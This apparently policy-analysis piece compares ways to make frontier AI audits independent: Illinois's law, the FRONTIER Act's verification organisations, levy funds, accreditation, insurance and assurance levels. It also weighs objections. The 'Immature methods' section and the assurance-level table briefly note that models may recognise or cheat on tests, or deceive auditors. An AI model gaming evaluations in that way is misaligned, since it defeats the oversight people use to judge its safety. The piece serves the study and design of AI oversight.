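Illinois's AI safety law requires developers to hire their own auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must be competent and financially independent of developers, but Kalkar and colleagues find that the law doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies. Because the developer hires the auditor, "financially independent" presumably still allows the auditor to accept a fee from it.

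This duty is still an improvement, because a developer can't stop being audited after a bad result, and it will have to give its auditor access and publish results. But it can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. A yearly audit may even increase the pressure on auditors to be lenient, because a firm that keeps its client happy can now expect work every year.

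### The FRONTIER Act

The bill treats developers differently according to their size. A large developer has had revenue above $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5bn and $10bn.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to have a yearly compliance audit. The developer could pay its auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither company could have a financial interest in the other. Microsoft therefore could not audit OpenAI, because it has invested in the company. Whether Accenture could audit Anthropic is less clear, because the bill's definitions don't specify whether a joint business like theirs counts as a financial interest.

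In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass easily, although the bill would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. Very large developers would therefore also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

The IVO would have more power than today's contracted testers:

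- The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
- It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for milder wording before the government saw it.
- If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this power.

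The developer would still choose which licensed IVO to use. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified proved inadequately protected. That threat would give an IVO a reason to be strict, which an ordinary contract does not. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether IVOs remained independent of the industry.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers for audits, risk disclosures and incident reports. Its sponsors aim that clause at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If a weak version of the bill passes, developers could face less oversight than the states would have required.

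The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### Ways to take the choice or the fee away from the developer

| Mechanism | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy into a common fund | The fund | Developers, through the levy | Whoever controls the fund controls the testing |
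| Assignment by a public body | The public body | Usually the company under review | The body needs the skill to choose well |
| Accreditation | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer can pick the mildest name on the list |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | It needs scarce staff and legal access |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |

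#### A levy

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. At 2025 spending levels, each leading company would have contributed between $10m and $50m, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. The fund would choose the assessors and move them to another company after a set period.

They would let the industry start the fund voluntarily, which would be quicker than waiting for a law but would make it easier for a company to leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta can't take back the $130m it put into a trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to keep adding money.

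Supporters of a levy often cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which American companies must fund by law. The board inspects the work of financial auditors, but companies still choose and pay those auditors themselves. It is therefore a useful but only partial precedent for a fund that chooses AI testers, because such a fund would be a bigger change.

#### Assignment and accreditation

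Britain's financial regulator can order a "skilled person" review of a firm. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. A regulator with the same power over AI companies could order a review after a worrying incident, without running a fund all year.

Accreditation keeps out incompetent testers and gives the others a licence that can be revoked. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certification, with specialist endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. Kalkar and colleagues would approve organisations only for particular kinds of work, so that one with expertise in classroom software could not certify a model's hacking abilities. They also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work to see how well evaluators perform when they don't know they are being tested. That is a good way to measure skill, but a developer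 could still choose a lenient tester from among the skilled ones.

#### Government testing

A government can test with classified information and without depending on developers' fees. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four ways of producing evaluations: by a government institute alone, by an institute with contractors, by outsiders with grants, and by the companies. They find the strongest case for public involvement where the risk is high and the information is sensitive, as with engineered pathogens. But government work uses a lot of public resources, and if the institute does everything itself, fewer outside organisations will learn to develop evaluations. Contractors can supply the missing expertise while the government still decides what to test.

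#### Insurance

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now tests cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie tell this story to argue that AI companies should act before their own first disaster.

An insurer has a better reason than a developer to want an accurate test. If it covers a developer for $1bn of harm, and the real chance of a full claim is 2% a year, it needs to charge at least $20m a year. If a lenient tester convinces it that the chance is 1%, it might charge only $10m and lose $10m a year on average, so it would soon look for a stricter tester.

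An insurer that covers losses only up to $1bn has no more reason to worry about a $1tn catastrophe than a $1bn one. One disaster could also produce claims against many customers at once, and insurers may exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurance would probably work best for frequent, moderate harms, which have enough past claims to set a price.

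### Following the money through a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues set out the most detailed proposal for a fund in November 2026. Suppose their scheme were law and a developer owed $2m for the evaluation of a new model.

1. The legislature has already decided which systems need an outside evaluation and made their developers pay in advance.
2. The developer pays the $2m to a fund administrator. The fee depends on the expected work, and a public body approves the fund's fees and budget.
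3. The administrator divides its income among five accounts: evaluations, a reserve for retests and disputes, research and training, public reporting, and running costs.
4. A designation body, which doesn't do any testing, has approved certain IVOs for this kind of work. Those that want the job submit a plan with the question, the version of the model, their methods and the evidence they need.
5. A committee on which developers and IVOs have no vote picks the winner. It looks at competence, security and conflicts of interest first, and compares prices only among the plans that pass. The developer can object that an IVO has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
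6. The IVO does the work. If the developer refuses to hand over a document, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If important evidence still doesn't arrive, the IVO can report that it could not reach a conclusion.
7. The administrator pays the IVO in stages for following its plan. The result doesn't affect the payment, and the administrator doesn't need to see it.
8. The developer and the designation body receive the full report. The public gets a short statement of what the IVO tested, what it concluded and what it could not examine. Regulators, courts and insurers decide what to do about the findings.

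The scheme removes the main incentive to soften a report, because the developer no longer decides whether to hire the IVO again. The designation body also reviews a sample of finished evaluations, and those reviews influence who gets the next job, so a careless or lenient report could cost an IVO money. The pollution trial in Gujarat combined much the same measures and sharply reduced false reports.

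Testers could still be biased for other reasons, such as hoping for a later job with the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would remove another source of bias by forbidding IVOs from selling advice to companies they evaluate.

The scheme also concentrates power. The fund administrator would have its own governing body but sit inside the designation body, so a government or industry that captured the designation body could influence both which testers qualify and which get work. Separating the two completely would be safer but would require another new institution. Most of the bodies in these steps don't exist yet.

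### What an audit can claim

An audit can be shallow no matter who pays for it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can claim | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | It found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
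| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, logs, incident records and interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas it did not sample, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Any system, record or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | It can see all major training runs and releases | Very sophisticated deception |
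| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as treaties, where one country has to trust that another country's companies are complying.

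In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if people invested heavily in the necessary research.

Some tests since then, such as SecureBio's hurried assessment of GPT-6 Astra, have fallen short of AAL-1. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI come closer to AAL-2, but Apollo is studying one kind of risk, and an AAL-2 audit covers the company's practices more broadly. OpenAI's limits on documents and interviews rule out AAL-3, where the auditor could examine anything.

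AAL-2 also requires auditors to have several sources of income, and AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay them. An Illinois auditor paid by the developer it audits therefore could not reach AAL-3, however good its access.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1m or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A single contribution of $10m to Koivula and Tlaie's fund would pay for at least 16 audits at AAL-1. Leading developers can afford these sums, so a shortage of qualified people is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money.

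### Objections

#### Too few testers

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. If a law requires more audits than they can do well, weaker firms will do the rest quickly and cheaply. A bad audit with official approval could be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

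Lawmakers can reduce this danger by giving the field time to grow. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and starting the audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. This trigger is sensible but weak, since several developers might then be competing for one IVO. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics to do audits part-time and letting a lead auditor subcontract specialist work.

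#### Immature methods

Even a member of Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of IVOs, admits in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the science of AI testing is nowhere near what serious oversight needs. Having an independent organisation run the tests doesn't make them reliable if models can recognise or cheat on them.

This is a good argument against strict pass marks, but a poor one against outside audits. Without outside audits, the public depends on companies that use the same immature methods and have more reason to interpret the results favourably. Auditors can also answer some important questions without new science, for example by checking a company's records to see whether staff followed a promised procedure or ignored a warning. Kalkar and colleagues would introduce stricter requirements as researchers validate the methods, and would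 require IVOs to say when no reliable method exists.

#### Leaks of secrets

Any outsider with access to a model's weights or training methods could leak them. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require compliance auditors to work on its premises, restrict their note-taking and stop them from removing documents. Secure computing can also help. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets both the developer and the evaluator protect their material, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

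To stop developers from using security as an excuse to limit access, the bill requires very large developers to tailor their restrictions narrowly and IVOs to report any important limit on their access. An arbitrator who could order disclosure, as in Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, would be a stronger protection.

#### Capture

A fund can stop developers from choosing their testers, but the available testers may still think like developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen and co-authors (2026), who warn of such a "monoculture". It would then make little difference which IVO the committee picked. Brundage and colleagues propose putting people from outside both industries on the board that oversees auditors. Having people such as teachers or doctors work alongside machine-learning experts would also help.

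Kalkar and colleagues object in particular to the focus on catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in damage, in a single incident. An assessment under that definition could ignore a model that gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice. (Two of the paper's four authors organise a project that tests AI in everyday use, so they have an interest in wider coverage, but the gap is real.)

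A legislature with few qualified testers could reasonably have them test for catastrophic risks first, because customers and lawsuits already give companies more reason to prevent ordinary harms than catastrophes. If it does, it should also say what the IVO verified whenever it calls a model "verified."

#### Cost to small companies

An audit costing $600,000 could stop a small startup from releasing a product. The main American audit proposals avoid this by covering only large developers. For a company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1bn in AI spending over three years, three annual audits at that price would equal less than 0.2% of that spending.

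The objection is stronger against Kalkar and colleagues' plan to also cover businesses that use other companies' models. They would require an outside evaluation only for risky uses, so a firm that screens job applicants with a model might need one, but a firm that drafts emails with the same model would not. They would also charge smaller companies less. The startup would still need information about the underlying model that only its developer has, and the plan would require the developer to give that information to the IVO.
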